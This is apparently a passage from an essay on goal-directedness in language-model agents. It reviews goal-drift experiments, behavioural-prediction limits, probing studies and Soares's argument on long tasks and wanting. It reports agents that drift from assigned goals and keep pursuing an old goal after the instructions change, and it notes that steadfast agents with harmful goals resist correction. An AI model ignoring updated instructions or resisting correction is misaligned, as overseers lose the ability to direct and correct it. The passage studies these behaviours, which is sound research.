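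Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue one goal temporarily for the sake of another. An agent might first make money so that the fund could later afford to cut emissions. Once the fund was large enough, the agent was supposed to buy clean stocks and sell the dirty ones. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. Some bought the wrong stocks, and some failed to sell the dirty stocks they already had. Ruth would do something similar if she went on making flashcards after the university allowed formula sheets. An agent that used Winikoff's Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) would stop pursuing profit as soon as it believed the fund had reached the required size.

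Newer models resist pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift. Each model then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen3 model mostly continued the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasoned first usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

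A similar failure occurred after the temporary goal. Many models that took over a drifted record put all their new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, although the instructions told them to use the whole budget. Misunderstanding may explain part of this. GPT-5-mini did much worse when Menon and colleagues removed the sentence saying that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so for that model, the effect of an unclear instruction could be mistaken for weak commitment.

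In another test, the experimenters changed the goal in the instructions halfway through but left the agent's own record in place. The versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that didn't reason first kept pursuing the old goal. Qwen3 had also kept to its goal when unhappy stakeholders wrote to it, but had drifted from it when it inherited a bad record. Its behavior can be described more simply as a tendency to continue whatever the record showed than as strong or weak commitment, either of which would fit only some of these results.

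This matters for the view that sustained pursuit needs intentions. Intentions, as Bratman describes them, resist reconsideration and guide further planning, and a person can say what they are for. An agent that continues a pattern also resists reconsideration, but it may lack the other two features. GPT-5.1's behaviour looks more like acting on an intention, because the model kept returning to the goal in its instructions however misleading the record was. Menon and colleagues point out that such steadfastness could also be dangerous, since an agent with a harmful goal would be harder to correct.

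### What behaviour leaves open

All these experiments infer what an agent is pursuing from what it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved that there are limits to how well an agent's behaviour can predict what it will do in a new setting. These limits hold even under generous assumptions: the observer knows the agent's goal, the agent always chooses what it believes is best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where it learned.

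One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a treatment works depends partly on the patient's blood pressure, which is high in 40% of patients. In the example, doctors use the AI for patients who also take a drug that always makes their blood pressure high. The table shows how often each treatment would help according to two sets of beliefs the AI might have.

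| | Patients seen so far, on either set of beliefs | Patients on the drug, first set | Patients on the drug, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | **80%** |
| Treatment B | **60%** | **80%** | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen, so it would have behaved the same way under either. Among all patients, 20% had high blood pressure and would recover on A, while 40% had high blood pressure and would recover on B. The data don't show how the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was never high would respond if it were, so A could help 20% to 80% of patients on the drug, and B 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

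In other cases the ranges don't overlap, and the observer can be sure that the agent will avoid some option. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows its surroundings have changed without knowing how, the observer can rule out nothing from its past behaviour.

This observer already knows the agent's goal, unlike the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but still can't predict what the agent will do, because the agent's past behaviour doesn't reveal all its beliefs. A defender of the goal-belief account can accept this result, because it shows that goals and beliefs are hard to discover from outside, not whether they would be enough to explain behaviour if someone knew them.

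### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can look for beliefs more directly in a language model than in a person. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through simple mazes. The model received the whole maze as text and had to reach a marked square.

In mazes where the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, it succeeded every time. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in otherwise identical mazes without the key (71.4% against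 75.5%).

The agent's attraction to the useless key resembles the "stray" desires that, according to Cox, nobody had observed, although the key had never served the agent's goal in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions didn't always override this association. An observer who knew only the agent's goal and the layout of the maze would have missed this.

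The agent also made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. To find out whether it was losing track of its goal or of the maze, the experimenters trained probes, which are small programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average.

This let Arghal and colleagues check whether each wrong move would have been right if the maze had matched the map they decoded. On average, 57.9% would have been. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. In terms of the students' formula, the agent in those cases still had the goal but acted on wrong beliefs.

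That conclusion needs some caution. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so an inaccurate map would make many wrong moves look right by chance. Also, about 87% of the agent's moves were correct for the real maze, compared with 82.5% for the decoded map. The experimenters attribute this gap to limiting the probe to a single goal square. The moves fitted the decoded map better when they allowed several likely squares, but some improvement was inevitable.

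A realist would also want to know whether the decoded map causes the agent's moves. To test this, the experimenters replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at a time, where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the experimenters altered every layer at once, at other points in the text. So the model contains information about the maze, but it isn't yet clear that the agent uses it in the form the probes recover.

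Before the agent reasoned, the probes recovered the map with 75% accuracy and the agent's next move with 41.5% accuracy. After it reasoned, their accuracy fell to 60% for the map and rose to about 66% for the next move. Reasoning seems to turn a description of the situation into a decision, which is the step that Smith's John failed to take. The results also suggest that more reasoning does something other than strengthen a goal, since the goal's location became harder to recover.

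### Whether long tasks require wanting

Language models have become able to do much longer tasks, and people disagree about whether this means they have come to want things. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argued that the ability to do long tasks and wanting go together. He was answering people who thought that language models had turned out to be capable without being "want-y". He defined wanting purely by behaviour, so that an agent wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He considered the connection almost a tautology, because long tasks are full of surprises and anything that finishes them must keep finding its way back towards the result.

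One critic commenting on the post agreed that more powerful systems would probably want more things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection. Part of the disagreement is about which system has the wants. Suppose someone asks a model how to reach a certain result, has a program carry out its advice, and asks again whenever something goes wrong. The whole arrangement steers towards the result, but the model only answers questions and would help just as readily with the opposite aim. Soares's defenders can consistently say that the arrangement still wants whatever its user has asked for, but anyone can replace that want by typing a new sentence, so it is much less stable than Ruth's.

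The ability to plan can also be separate from having the relevant goal. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle the house. A company can leave its planning to a board of directors, and a patient in a coma can have a doctor act on their wishes. Developers could similarly build a system with separate components for holding the goal, making plans and carrying them out. Such a system might not work as well as a single agent, because an agent often has to decide what to find out next, which depends on its goal.

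The experiments since 2023 partly support Soares. Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a pace that would multiply it by 35 in three years. Over roughly the same period, models also became much better at keeping to a goal under pressure. But newer models are better at most things, so both abilities could have improved without one requiring the other.

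Long tasks can also require two different abilities, avoiding mistakes and adapting to changes. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers because it rarely made a mistake, and nothing in that task interfered with its progress. Soares's argument concerns tasks in which obstacles do arise, where the relevant ability may be adapting to changes. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested persistence, dexterity and adaptability separately, using simple tasks. Scores on one short test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Soares would expect this kind of correlation, though again a general improvement in models could produce much of it.

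Soares's definition makes his claim easier to defend but less useful for explaining persistence. If wanting an outcome just means reaching it despite obstacles, then an agent's wanting the outcome doesn't explain why it kept going. Saying that the agent wants the outcome can still help predict what it will do. Someone who has seen GPT-5.1 return to its goal after one misleading record can predict that it will do so after another, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.
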